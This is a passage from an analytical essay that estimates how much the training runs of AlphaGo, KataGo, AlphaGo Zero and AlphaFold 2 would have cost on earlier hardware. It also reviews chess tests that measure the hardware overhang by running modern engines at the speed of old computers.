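Multiplying these factors gives a saving of about 9.1 times, well short of 50. This assumes that the savings are independent, which they may not be. Wu thinks 9.1 is an underestimate, because several components were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. Starting with a small network, as Leela Zero had done, must also have helped.

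Only two of the six ideas, predicting the opponent's reply and using Go-specific inputs, clearly predate AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017. Together they account for a factor of two. DeepMind had deliberately left out Go knowledge to show that a program could manage without it, so AlphaZero needed part of its extra compute because its method was general.

More was possible without AlphaGo Zero than the publication dates suggest. CGI's researchers had used ownership and score prediction to learn from existing games, and global pooling came from image recognition. Neither technique required an existing self-play program. Adding these two to the older pair gives a factor of 5.3. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from varied search length and policy target pruning, which solve problems that arise only when a network learns from its own searches.

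### What AutoGo's few thousand dollars bought

Eric Jang's AutoGo (2026) looks like the next big drop in cost. Jang told Dwarkesh that he was donated about $10,000 of computing. He spent up to $4,000 on exploratory research and about $3,000 on the final run. His preliminary count is 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 12,000 for KataGo.

The two figures measure different things. Jang describes AutoGo on its website as a network "trained from self-play". But he told Dwarkesh that the version he had put online got its strength from best-response training, in which a new network learns to beat a fixed opponent, in this case KataGo. At the time of the interview, he was still checking whether he could train a strong program starting from random play.

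Jang also used KataGo to test AutoGo's strength. On 6 April 2026, AutoGo won 80 of 104 games (77%) against a KataGo network. His code for training from scratch by self-play alone is in a folder dated 26 April, after the test, so the program he tested had presumably trained against KataGo. A program can learn to exploit the mistakes of the opponent it trains against without becoming stronger in general, so the 77% is hard to interpret. Jang makes a much more modest claim in his notes on the code, where he writes that his best model "plays OK but has some bugs". It misjudges which groups of stones are alive, which he attributes to the simplified scoring rules used in training.

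A few thousand dollars was therefore enough to train a strong Go program when KataGo was available for free. Training a superhuman program from scratch in 2026 probably also costs little, but AutoGo has not shown this.

A chess project gives better evidence of how little computing self-play now needs. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program from random play on eight GPUs for two and a half days, or 20 GPU-days. With 100,000 search steps per move, it narrowly outscored a restricted version of Stockfish 13, a leading chess program, and reached a rating of about 3,250 on a scale based on such matches. Without search, its rating was about 1,660. Like KataGo's network, Braun's uses global pooling and an extra move-prediction target, so at least some of those ideas are useful outside Go.

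### Cheaper chips, better methods and a known goal

The fiftyfold saving from ELF to KataGo came entirely from better methods and engineering. Both trained on V100s, and Wu's count of network evaluations doesn't depend on hardware.

Newer chips helped AutoGo. Jang says half as many desktop GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation can now replace KataGo's V100s. He also found that some of KataGo's methods had become less important. Varying the search length made little difference in his experiments, and he didn't need the extra prediction targets when he trained against KataGo. He suspects that the savings from many such methods fade as hardware improves. But this was his impression from unreviewed experiments, and KataGo's games and networks had given him a head start. He had hoped to build a strong program by using scale in place of KataGo's methods, but had not managed it by the time of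 the interview.

The benefit of knowing that the goal can be reached is harder to measure, because it is mostly experiments that nobody has to run. Even with a published method, Jang spent roughly as much on exploration as on the final run. DeepMind didn't know which approach would work, so its exploration must have been far more expensive than Jang's, but the 41 TPU-years include only a successful run.

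Jang argues that being first always takes much more computing than catching up. A later team can copy an existing system or train against it, which AlphaZero's developers could not do. The first team also cares more about getting a result than about limiting the computing it uses. Dwarkesh pointed out that AlphaGo Zero used about 3 × 10^23 operations, far more than other AI systems of its time. Jang attributed this to researchers with plentiful computing having little reason to use less. If so, the size of DeepMind's runs reflects how much computing it had available more than how much Go required.

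Wu also benefited from knowing from the start that self-play could produce a superhuman program. KataGo used no outside games for training, but in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes it as an extension of the technology behind AlphaZero.

### Does a fast fall mean an earlier start was possible?

If the price of computing halves every two years, a fiftyfold saving equals between five and six halvings. In the hindsight counterfactual, a sponsor who already had KataGo's recipe could therefore afford the training run about 11 years before a sponsor who had only ELF's.

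But the comparison starts with AlphaZero and ELF, which took unusually large amounts of compute to train. The four weeks of training listed for the first AlphaGo, on 50 GPUs, amount to only 3.8 GPU-years. KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years, more than a third as much, although it was much stronger, used no human games and ran on faster chips. DeepMind greatly increased its training compute after beating Lee Sedol, partly to show that a program could learn without human games. KataGo therefore shows that AlphaZero and ELF could have been trained with much less compute, but it is weak evidence on whether AlphaGo could have arrived earlier.

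Some of the savings also depended on what people had learned from earlier runs. Wu knew from the first AlphaGo that games played without search were good enough for learning to judge positions. A Leela Zero contributor's informal experiment suggested that learning to choose moves needed hundreds of search steps. KataGo's varied search length combines these two findings. Wu also measured KataGo's progress in about 21,000 test games that included Leela Zero and ELF, which let him compare its training efficiency with theirs.

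Even so, finding these efficiency gains did not take much computing. Wu's ten two-day comparison runs took about as long in total as KataGo's main run. Many of the improvements came from ordinary debugging. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, major bug fixes and minor optimisations more than halved KataGo's training time within months. Its June run matched an earlier one-week run in a little over three days, on slightly less hardware.

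A small team could thus make self-play much cheaper once it had a working version to improve. In the money-only counterfactual, however, a team in 2008 would have had to find that working version first, and the replications don't show how long that would have taken. If the team had found one, KataGo's history suggests that the cost would have fallen quickly and that the team would not have needed AlphaZero's budget for long.

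### Protein models trained faster, but not much cheaper

AlphaFold 2 used far less hardware than AlphaZero. DeepMind trained it on 128 third-generation TPU cores for eleven days (seven for the first stage and four for fine-tuning), or 3.9 core-years. Each chip has two cores, so the training needed only 64 chips at a time.

DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold 2 network in 2021 but not its training code. An academic team that included AlQuraishi wrote its own version, OpenFold, and reported in 2022 that OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy after being trained from scratch. The training took tens of thousands of GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. AlphaFold 2's had taken about 34,000 TPU core-hours, and an A100 has roughly five times the peak speed of one of those cores. OpenFold therefore shows no sign of the reduction in training compute that KataGo achieved.

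Later projects focused on shortening training time. FastFold cut it from 11 days to 67 hours with up to 512 A100s. In 2024, Nvidia's ScaleFold completed the first stage of training in 10 hours instead of the original week, using up to 2,080 of the newer H100 GPUs. That is at most 20,800 GPU-hours, close to the roughly 21,500 core-hours AlphaFold 2 used for the same stage, even though an H100 has about 16 times the peak speed of one of the original TPU cores. ScaleFold finished sooner mainly because it used many more chips at once, each of them more powerful.

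Some newer models have simpler designs but rely on earlier models' predictions. Apple's SimpleFold, from 2025, doesn't use MSAs or AlphaFold 2's triangle updates. Its training set includes about 9 million predicted structures, many of them from AlphaFold, alongside experimental ones. OpenFold's training data also included AlphaFold 2 predictions. As with AutoGo's training against KataGo, the cost of the new run leaves out the cost of the earlier system it depended on, and no team before AlphaFold could have saved money this way.

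The argument from falling computing requirements is therefore much weaker for proteins than for Go. Even a fiftyfold cut in the computing for AlphaFold 2's final training run would have saved fewer than four core-years. The teams that later retrained AlphaFold 2 started from a published design, so they did not have to repeat the trial and error that had led DeepMind to it.

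## What the training runs would have cost on earlier hardware

In 2005, someone who already knew the method would have paid between about $250,000 and $1.1 million for the computing to train the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaFold 2 would have cost slightly more, and AlphaGo Zero at least $21 million. These figures cover only the final, successful training run for each system. They are rough because they combine estimates of the number of operations in each run and the price per operation in 2005, and either could be off by a factor of two or more.

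### What AlphaGo Zero cost in 2017

Two $35 million figures circulate for AlphaGo Zero, and they measure different things. The first is the price of hardware. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reports that Hassabis said DeepMind had trained the system on equipment costing as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used that equipment for other projects.

The second is a rental price, which *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) works out from DeepMind's published details. In the shorter of its two runs, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in 72 hours, taking about 0.4 seconds per move on machines with four TPUs each. If a game lasts 211 moves, the number of machines is

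4,900,000 × 211 × 0.4 seconds / 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,595

or 6,380 TPUs. At Google's public price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, three days cost about $3 million. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network twice as deep, which brings its price to about $35 million.

Google did not pay its own public prices. Carey guessed that its internal cost was about a tenth as high, or roughly $3 million for the final run. He estimated that the whole project, including earlier experiments, cost about $10 million. He also made an estimate from the price of the hardware, which gave $10–30 million, so the $10 million figure is the point where two rough ranges meet.

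Most of this spending went toward making the program stronger than it had to be to surpass humans. After 36 hours of its shorter training run, AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Those 36 hours would have cost about $1.5 million at public prices.

### Counting the operations

Pricing a run on older machines requires a count of its arithmetic. When nobody has published one, the usual estimate is

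operations = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a program achieves. OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience, and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, lists 3.8 × 10^20 operations for training the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The formula gives a similar total of 1.7 × 10^20 operations for fifty Nvidia K40 GPUs running for four weeks at 33% utilization, or 3.4 × 10^20 for the same number of faster K80s. Epoch AI lists five times as many operations, 1.9 × 10^21, for the version that beat Lee Sedol.

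AlphaGo Zero's training run was far larger. Carey uses a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. The total is 1.6 × 10^23 operations, about half the figure Dwarkesh quoted to Jang. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as the first AI systems trained with over 10^23 operations, and says they used more than ten times as much computation as any earlier system. Three years later, the language model GPT-3 needed only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

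KataGo trained for 19 days on 27 V100s. A V100 is rated at about 16 trillion operations a second in ordinary arithmetic and 125 trillion in a less precise mode designed for neural networks. At 33% utilisation, the run would have taken 2.3 × 10^20 operations at the lower speed or 1.8 × 10^21 at the higher one. The true figure is probably between the two.

AlphaFold 2 trained for eleven days on 128 TPU cores, each rated at about 60 trillion operations a second. If the cores averaged a third of that speed, training took about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. This estimate may be too high, since AlphaFold 2 spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory.

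Published counts of training operations don't always cover the same work. Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10^20 operations for AlphaZero, while OpenAI's estimate is more than 300 times higher. Epoch AI's figure may leave out the self-play games, which account for most of the computing.

### What a dollar bought

The next step is to convert operations into money. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) does this by spreading the price of a chip over its working life, which it assumes to be two years:

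operations per dollar = (rated speed / price) × utilisation × working life in seconds

Nvidia's GTX 580, a graphics card for video games, sold for about $500 when it launched in late 2010. Researchers at the University of Toronto used two of them to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 drew many researchers to neural networks. OpenAI gives the card's speed as 1.58 trillion operations a second.

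The card is only part of the expense. In large training projects since 2015, the chips have made up an average of 44% of the cost of hardware and energy, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found. At that ratio, each GTX 580 costs about $1,100 once it has a computer around it, a network and electricity. With two years of use at 33%,

1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 63,000,000 / 1,100 ≈ 3 × 10^16 operations per dollar

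At this rate, the run that produced AlexNet used about $17 of computing.

Prices for earlier years depend on how fast computing was getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's trend for graphics cards, operations per dollar double every 2.5 years. Carey cites a faster long-run trend for computing in general, a tenfold increase every four years. At these rates, the same operations would have cost 1.7 to 3.2 times as much in 2008 as in 2010, 4 to 18 times as much in 2005, and 16 to 316 times as much in 2000.

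### The backdated bill

The table applies those multiples to each recipe. The 2012 column is based on the GTX 580, which was still in use that year, although better cards had come out. The prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| Final training run | Operations | 2012 (GTX 580) | 2008 | 2005 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 3.8 × 10^20 | $13,000 | $22,000–40,000 | $50,000–230,000 | $200,000–4 million |
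| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 1.9 × 10^21 | $63,000 | $110,000–200,000 | $250,000–1.1 million | $1–20 million |
| KataGo (2019) | 0.2–1.8 × 10^21 | $8,000–60,000 | $13,000–190,000 | $30,000–1.1 million | $120,000–19 million |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 1.6 × 10^23 | $5.3 million | $9–17 million | $21–95 million | $85 million–1.7 billion |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2.4 × 10^21 | $80,000 | $140,000–250,000 | $320,000–1.4 million | $1.3–25 million |

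The same runs can be expressed in machine-months, where a machine is whatever $1,100 bought that year, including its share of the network and electricity.

| Final training run | 2012 | 2008 | 2005 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 280 | 480–880 | 1,100–4,900 | 4,400–88,000 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 1,400 | 2,400–4,400 | 5,500–25,000 | 22,000–440,000 |
| KataGo (2019) | 170–1,300 | 290–4,200 | 670–23,000 | 2,700–420,000 |
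| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 120,000 | 200,000–370,000 | 470,000–2.1 million | 1.9–37 million |
| AlphaFold 2 | 1,800 | 3,000–5,500 | 7,000–31,000 | 28,000–550,000 |

With 1,000 machines in 2005, the run for the Lee Sedol version would have taken between about six months and two years.

The 2008 range can be checked against a real graphics card, Nvidia's GTX 280, which came out that year at about $650 and was rated at 0.93 trillion operations a second. By the same method, training the Fan Hui version of AlphaGo on that card would have cost $29,000, in the middle of the range.

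The graphics cards of 2000 could not run general programs, so they can't be used as a comparison. But that year engineers at the University of Kentucky built a cluster of ordinary PCs, called KLAT2, for about $41,000. It sustained around 64 billion operations a second on a standard test of matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the work in neural networks. Training the Fan Hui version on copies of KLAT2 would have cost about $3.9 million, at the top of the range. The upper figures are therefore the realistic ones for 2000, and probably for 2005 too.

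All of these figures may still be too low. For 2017 hardware, the method gives a cost of under $1 million for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, whereas Carey guessed $3 million. The figures differ partly because the method assumes a buyer who picks the best-value card and keeps it busy for two years.

### How much depends on the recipe

The choice of training method can affect the cost of a run more than a decade of hardware progress does. KataGo's 2019 run used about 90 to 700 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, that reduction equals 8 to 11 years of hardware progress. On the slower trend for graphics cards, it equals 16 to 24 years.

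Suppose a sponsor was willing to spend $1 million on the final run. AlphaGo Zero would have come within reach in about 2016, a year before DeepMind built it. With KataGo's recipe, the date moves back to somewhere between 2001 and 2005. (These dates assume the faster trend before 2010 and the slower one afterwards.)

About a year after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the same level with about an eighth of the computing, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The full AlphaZero run used 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached that level a little over halfway through. A price based on AlphaGo Zero is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum cost of a superhuman Go program.

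The original AlphaGo is a better comparison. Training the version that beat Lee Sedol would have come within a $1 million budget in about 2005, around the same time as KataGo on the less favourable count. Having KataGo's 2019 method early, instead of AlphaGo's 2016 one, might therefore have saved a few years or none. KataGo's advantage is clearer if the sponsor would settle for professional strength. Wu's two-day runs reached roughly that level with about a tenth of the full run's computing, which would have cost between $3,000 and $110,000 in 2005.

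KataGo's price also depends on the version. The 2019 run took 513 V100-days. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the strongest network from KataGo's third major run took 6,730, and that a later version trained with volunteers' help took at least 15,881. In 2005, the later version would have cost at least 31 times as much as the 2019 run, or roughly $1 million to $33 million.

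AlphaFold 2's final run also reaches $1 million in about 2005, but here there is no KataGo to provide a cheaper alternative.

### What the final run leaves out

A real project also uses computing on many runs that don't work. For four large language models, Cottier and colleagues estimated that development took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. Company accounts suggest a larger multiple. Epoch AI found that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese AI companies Z.ai and MiniMax, which means the full budgets were roughly 4 to 10 times what the final runs took. Those budgets also cover research on other products, so these multiples are probably too high for a single project with a known method, though they could easily be too low for a team that still has to find one.

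Salaries would have cost more than computing. Cottier and colleagues use $330,000 a year as typical total pay for AI researchers. At that rate, AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people would have cost $5–6.6 million a year. The final training run for the version that played Lee Sedol would have cost at most $200,000 on 2008 hardware, or $2 million with a tenfold allowance for experiments. Even at half those salaries, a two-year project in 2008 would have spent more on staff than on computing.

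A sponsor would also have needed the cash to buy the machines up front. The costs in the table cover only the part of the hardware's life that each run uses up, and Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware outright costs 10 to 100 times more. To finish the Lee Sedol version's run in one month in 2005, a sponsor would have needed 5,500 to 25,000 machines, costing $6–28 million. The sponsor could have bought fewer machines and accepted a longer run, but each retry after a failure would have taken just as long.

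The lower prices for 2005 depend on graphics cards, which were then hard to use for anything but graphics. Nvidia released CUDA, its tools for writing general programs on its cards, only in 2007. Before then, programmers had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing images, and a few did. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of training large models on graphics cards to a 2005 paper, and the first image-recognition networks of AlphaGo's general type to run on them to 2006. By 2009, researchers at Stanford had trained a network with 100 million adjustable values on graphics cards. A determined team with money could have used graphics cards before 2007, but it would have had to write much of the software itself.

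Using hundreds of GPUs at once was even harder. According to OpenAI, most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few researchers had the software to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, large results used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns.

This obstacle matters less for self-play. Each machine can play its own games and send back only the results, so the work splits easily across cheap computers with slow connections. In AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, about 6,400 TPUs played games while only 64 GPUs updated the network. AlphaFold 2's training could not be split as easily, because all 128 cores worked on the same network and had to combine their results after every step.

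Memory is another problem specific to AlphaFold 2. Its table of pairs needs four times the space for a chain twice as long. Each TPU core had 16 gigabytes of memory, while the GTX 580s used for AlexNet had 3 and the GTX 280 had 1. A team in 2008 would have had to train on shorter pieces of protein, shrink the network, or spread one protein across several cards. Each of these would have reduced accuracy or slowed training, and the table of estimates doesn't account for them. AlphaGo's networks were small enough to fit on the older cards.

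### What people were spending at the time

Training runs at the time were far smaller than AlphaGo's. The largest that Epoch AI lists for 2000, for a language model from the University of Montreal, took 6.3 × 10^15 operations, and AlphaGo's Fan Hui version took 60,000 times as many. The largest for 2007, for another language model, used 1,500 processors and took 1.4 × 10^18 operations, still 270 times fewer than AlphaGo. Epoch AI lists no larger run from the next five years.

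The cost of a chip explains little of this. AlexNet's $17 of computing was a tiny fraction of what a university could afford. Sevilla and colleagues found that the computing used in training runs doubled every 21 months until 2010, about the pace of Moore's law, and then about every six months. They also found a separate group of very large runs, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, which they attribute to companies with bigger budgets. The sudden rise could mean that spending had been well below what was possible, but it could equally mean that researchers before 2010 had no method that would have made good use of more computing.

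Other kinds of computing did attract large sums. In 1999 IBM committed $100 million to Blue Gene, a supercomputer intended partly for protein folding. That sum is four times the highest price in the table for AlphaFold 2's final run, had it been done in 2000.

The closest precedent in games is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue in its match against Lee Sedol. They multiply the improvement in processors over twenty years, about 100-fold, by the increase in the number of processors, about 75-fold. The estimate covers only the computing power used during play and excludes training.

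The factor of 75 is doubtful. It seems to come from dividing the 2,200 chips in AlphaGo's largest test configuration by the 30 main processors in Deep Blue. But Deep Blue also had 480 processors built specially for chess, which did most of its computation. Dividing by 480 gives a factor of about 5 and a total of about 460. However, counting a GPU as equal to an ordinary processor understates the gap, and the match against Lee Sedol used 48 TPUs instead. The gap is perhaps a factor of hundreds or thousands, and no single number for it deserves much confidence.

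We can still roughly estimate a date from the ratio. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, Deep Blue's hardware budget would have bought 460 times Deep Blue's computing power by about 2008 and 7,500 times by 2012 or 2013.

### Ten or twenty years earlier

Brundage doubted that DeepMind's algorithms could have produced a superhuman player 10 or 20 years earlier. This doubt concerns the hindsight counterfactual, in which researchers already had those algorithms, so we can test it against the price estimates.

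For 1996, he is almost certainly right. Extending the two price trends back that far gives a cost of between $3 million and $200 million for the Lee Sedol version's final run, and KLAT2's price suggests that the true figure is nearer the top of that range. Playing the match would have been even harder, because a match needs the whole machine at once. If each of the 176 GPUs used against Fan Hui was rated at 5 to 10 trillion operations a second, which was typical in 2015, equivalent hardware in 1996 would have cost at least $30 million and perhaps nearly $4 billion.

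In 2006, however, a large technology company or a government could have paid for the project. The final training run would have cost between $190,000 and $630,000, and the match hardware between $2 million and $12 million. Adding a team of DeepMind's size for two years brings the total to around $15–25 million. The 48 TPUs used against Lee Sedol may have been faster than the 176 GPUs, which would raise the cost of the match hardware, but AlphaGo Master was much stronger and needed only four TPUs.

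The team in 2006 would have had to write its own software for the graphics cards or pay more for ordinary processors. That could have added a year or two but would not have made the project impossible, so Brundage's claim is probably wrong for 2006 if a rich sponsor already had the recipe. Without the recipe, the same $25 million would have had to pay for finding it.

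## Running modern game programs at the speed of old computers

The price estimates assume that a later program would have worked well on older machines. In chess, hobbyists have checked this by slowing a recent program to the speed of a 1990s computer and measuring how well it plays. If it plays better than the programs of that time, the difference comes from software and measures the hardware overhang.

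### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop

In August 2020 a LessWrong user called Hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, described tests of Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of the leading chess program. It doesn't use a neural network. It searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with hand-written rules, so its strength depends on how many positions it can examine before it has to move. Hippke could therefore imitate a slow computer by giving Stockfish less time on a fast one:

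time on new machine = time on old machine × (old speed / new speed)

If the old machine examines 10,000 positions a second and the new one 10 million, three minutes on the old machine equals 0.18 seconds on the new one.

Hippke ran about 10,000 games in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He converted each speed into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and looked up when desktop processors had reached it. Stockfish needed 68 MIPS for an Elo rating of 2,850, about Kasparov's level when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Intel's 486-DX4, which came out in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. Stockfish would have reached a rating of about 3,000 on a good 1997 desktop.

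Three details could distort this result, though none by very much. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, far more than a home computer had in 1994, but he later found that the amount makes a difference of only a few Elo points. Old chips also examine fewer positions per instruction. A Pentium-150 examines about 20 positions a second for each MIPS, compared with 47 on a modern AMD Ryzen, so matching machines by MIPS overstates the old machines' performance by roughly two years of hardware progress. Finally, modern programs can look up perfect play in endgame tables, which cover every position with only a few pieces left. The largest tables take up 140 terabytes but add only about 50 Elo points.

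### Three years early, or ten

Hippke compares desktop computers with each other and estimates the hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The 486-DX4 came out three years before Deep Blue's victory, but that shorter gap is between a desktop and a supercomputer.

Ordinary PCs took much longer than Deep Blue to overtake the best humans. In 2005 the chess software company ChessBase declared, in *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur*, that a program on standard hardware would win any regular tournament. The research group AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), dates the first PC program rated above any human to 2006, twelve years after the 486-DX4. The longer figure is more useful here because it keeps the hardware budget roughly constant.

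Hippke revised the estimate in July 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by counting positions instead of using MIPS. He started from Stockfish 8's published rating of 3,302 at 17.5 million positions per move, then repeatedly halved its thinking time and measured how much strength it lost. The last column below converts his counts to positions per second by dividing them by 180, since tournament players get about three minutes a move.

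| Positions per move | Elo | Positions per second needed at three minutes a move |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 97,000 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 6,100 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 1,500 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 760 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 380 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 95 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 24 |

Halving the computing power lowers a program's rating by 14 points at the top of the range and by more than 300 at the bottom. The overhang therefore shrinks for very old machines, where even a clever program misses too much because it can examine only a few thousand positions.

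Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on 1997 hardware, three years later than he first estimated. That date is hard to derive from his own table. Stockfish must search about 83,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2,850, or 460 a second at three minutes a move, and his list of benchmarks gives 1,000 a second for a 386 processor from 1989. His rule of thumb for dating speeds gives about 85,000 positions a second in 1997. The 1997 date therefore fits these figures only if the computer has about one second per move, and the graph may plot positions per move as positions per second.

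These ratings come from games between programs and may differ from human ratings. But even if they are 200 points too high, Stockfish would need to search only about 1,900 positions a second to match Kasparov. Hippke also found that testing versions of Stockfish against each other exaggerates the differences between them, so the slowed versions are probably stronger than the table indicates. The gap between desktops is therefore probably at least ten years and could be fifteen.

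### Real 486s, handhelds and a phone

A few people have run modern programs on old computers. In 2017 a forum user called hammerklavier reported in the thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* that he had got the chess program Stockfish 6 working after more than two years of failed attempts. It examined about 1,000 positions a second on a 33 MHz 386, between 1,000 and 2,000 on a 33 MHz 486, and between 6,200 and 7,400 on a 75 MHz Pentium. Stockfish's table of positions used four of the 386's 16 megabytes of memory. These tests measured only speed, and hammerklavier played no rated games. Later in the thread, the chess programming enthusiast Vincent Lejeune estimated that Stockfish 11 would be rated 2,900 to 2,950 on the Pentium.

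One small match used comparable hardware. In a 2016 forum thread, *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, Lejeune asked how strong Stockfish would be on a 486. Another user had run Stockfish 6 at 5,000 positions a second on a chip about as fast as a 50 MHz 486. It scored 12.5 points in 14 games against MChess, a leading program from 1991. MChess was running at 300,000 positions a second, about 150 times its original speed.

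The tester guessed that Stockfish's rating on the old chip was 2,600 to 2,800, which looks cautious. He remembered MChess being rated about 2,400 on a real 486. If each doubling of speed added even 50 points, the faster MChess would have been rated about 2,760. Stockfish scored 12.5 out of 14 against it, which implies a rating some 370 points higher, above 3,100. Fourteen games leave a wide margin of error, which easily includes Kasparov's level.

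Another user in the same thread cut Stockfish's thinking time to 1/2,400 of normal. Stockfish then played 40 games against a program rated 2,604 and had a performance rating of 2,722, give or take 90 points.

Games against people avoid the problem of matching computer and human ratings. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports that a handheld computer running Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament there in August 2009. ChessBase, which sold the program, put its performance rating at 2,938. Pocket Fritz examined around 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. According to *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, later programs could examine so few positions because they concentrated on the strongest lines of play, whereas Deep Blue apparently spent much of its time on bad moves.

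In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) describes a match he set up after hearing two strong players say that chess programs had improved only because computers had. Komodo 8 ran on a smartphone, and a top program from 2006 ran on a desktop about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two, but it should have lost badly if hardware explained all the progress. Silver stopped after six games because he had to enter every move by hand, and he was writing for ChessBase, which sells Komodo.

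### An old program on a new computer

The opposite experiment runs an old program on modern hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of both tests. He wanted to separate general software improvements from those that help only on bigger computers. A new program's advantage over an old one comes mainly from the general improvements when both run on an old machine, and from both kinds when they run on a new one.

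In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke matched Rebel 6, a leading program from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the result could not show whether Rebel was 1,000 Elo points weaker or 2,000. A longer run on rented servers produced 18 draws and no Rebel wins in 1,911 games, which implies a gap of about 940 points.

Stockfish 13's rating on that hardware was 3,630, so Rebel's was about 2,690. Rebel's rating on a Pentium 90 in 1996 was 2,415. More than twenty years of faster chips therefore added about 275 points to Rebel, and later software added more than three times as many. Rebel's two ratings come from different lists, so this split is rough.

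The saving from better software also depends on the level of play. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel on modern hardware while examining about 1/800 as many positions. Christiano estimated from Hippke's data that a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship, where the standard was lower, with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. The second figure is closer to the hindsight counterfactual, because a team in 1995 would have had only 1995 machines. Like KataGo's fiftyfold saving, it equals about 11 years of falling prices, close to Hippke's original estimate.

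In a comparison over a shorter period, hardware and software contributed more equally. Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times more computing to match the 2021 version, and an eightfold increase closed only 30–50% of the rating gap. Hippke attributes the rest to software, though he tested only fast games.

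### Why neural networks suffer more on slow machines

Stockfish 8 is an imperfect stand-in for AlphaGo because it lacks the neural networks AlphaGo depended on. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's approach. Leela still reached a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish reached the same rating with half the computing, and Leela fell further behind at slower speeds.

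Hand-written rules can score a chess position in relatively few operations. A large neural network needs millions or billions, so a slow processor can evaluate very few positions per move. Home computers in the early 1990s had no graphics chips that could help. A contributor to *The future of computer chess* argues that new hardware makes different kinds of program practical, as well as speeding up old ones.

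Memory is another obstacle. Stockfish 12, from 2020, added a small neural network designed for ordinary processors. The network's weights take up about 20 megabytes, and Lejeune recalled in the thread on old processors that a typical 486 had only 4 to 8 megabytes of memory. Another user replied, without testing the idea, that one could shrink the network to fit and that this would probably be the best approach in any era.

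A good network also can't replace search in chess. In a later test from that thread, a user limited the new Stockfish to looking one move ahead, and it lost 8–0 to a 1993 program running on modern hardware. The old program examined about 15 million positions per move, and Stockfish examined about 4,000.

### What the same test would look like in Go

In Go, a single evaluation of the board achieves much more. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo ranks as a 5-dan amateur on the Online Go Server when it runs on one processor core with one playout per move, which means it evaluates the current position once and plays the move its network rates highest. The best programs of 2012 were at about 5 dan on another server, though they needed far more than one evaluation per move, so the commenter went too far in adding that old programs couldn't reach this rank even on large clusters.

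One can work out roughly what this would have required of an old computer. KataGo's final 2019 network has 20 blocks, each with two main layers. Each layer combines 256 channels over a three-by-three window at all 361 points of the board. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, one evaluation takes about

20 × 2 × 9 × 256² × 361 × 2 ≈ 17 billion operations

A 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997 could do at most about one such operation per clock cycle, so each evaluation would take about a minute. With three minutes per move, it could do about three evaluations. The weights would take up about 95 megabytes of memory, more than most home computers had, but a buyer could have added more.

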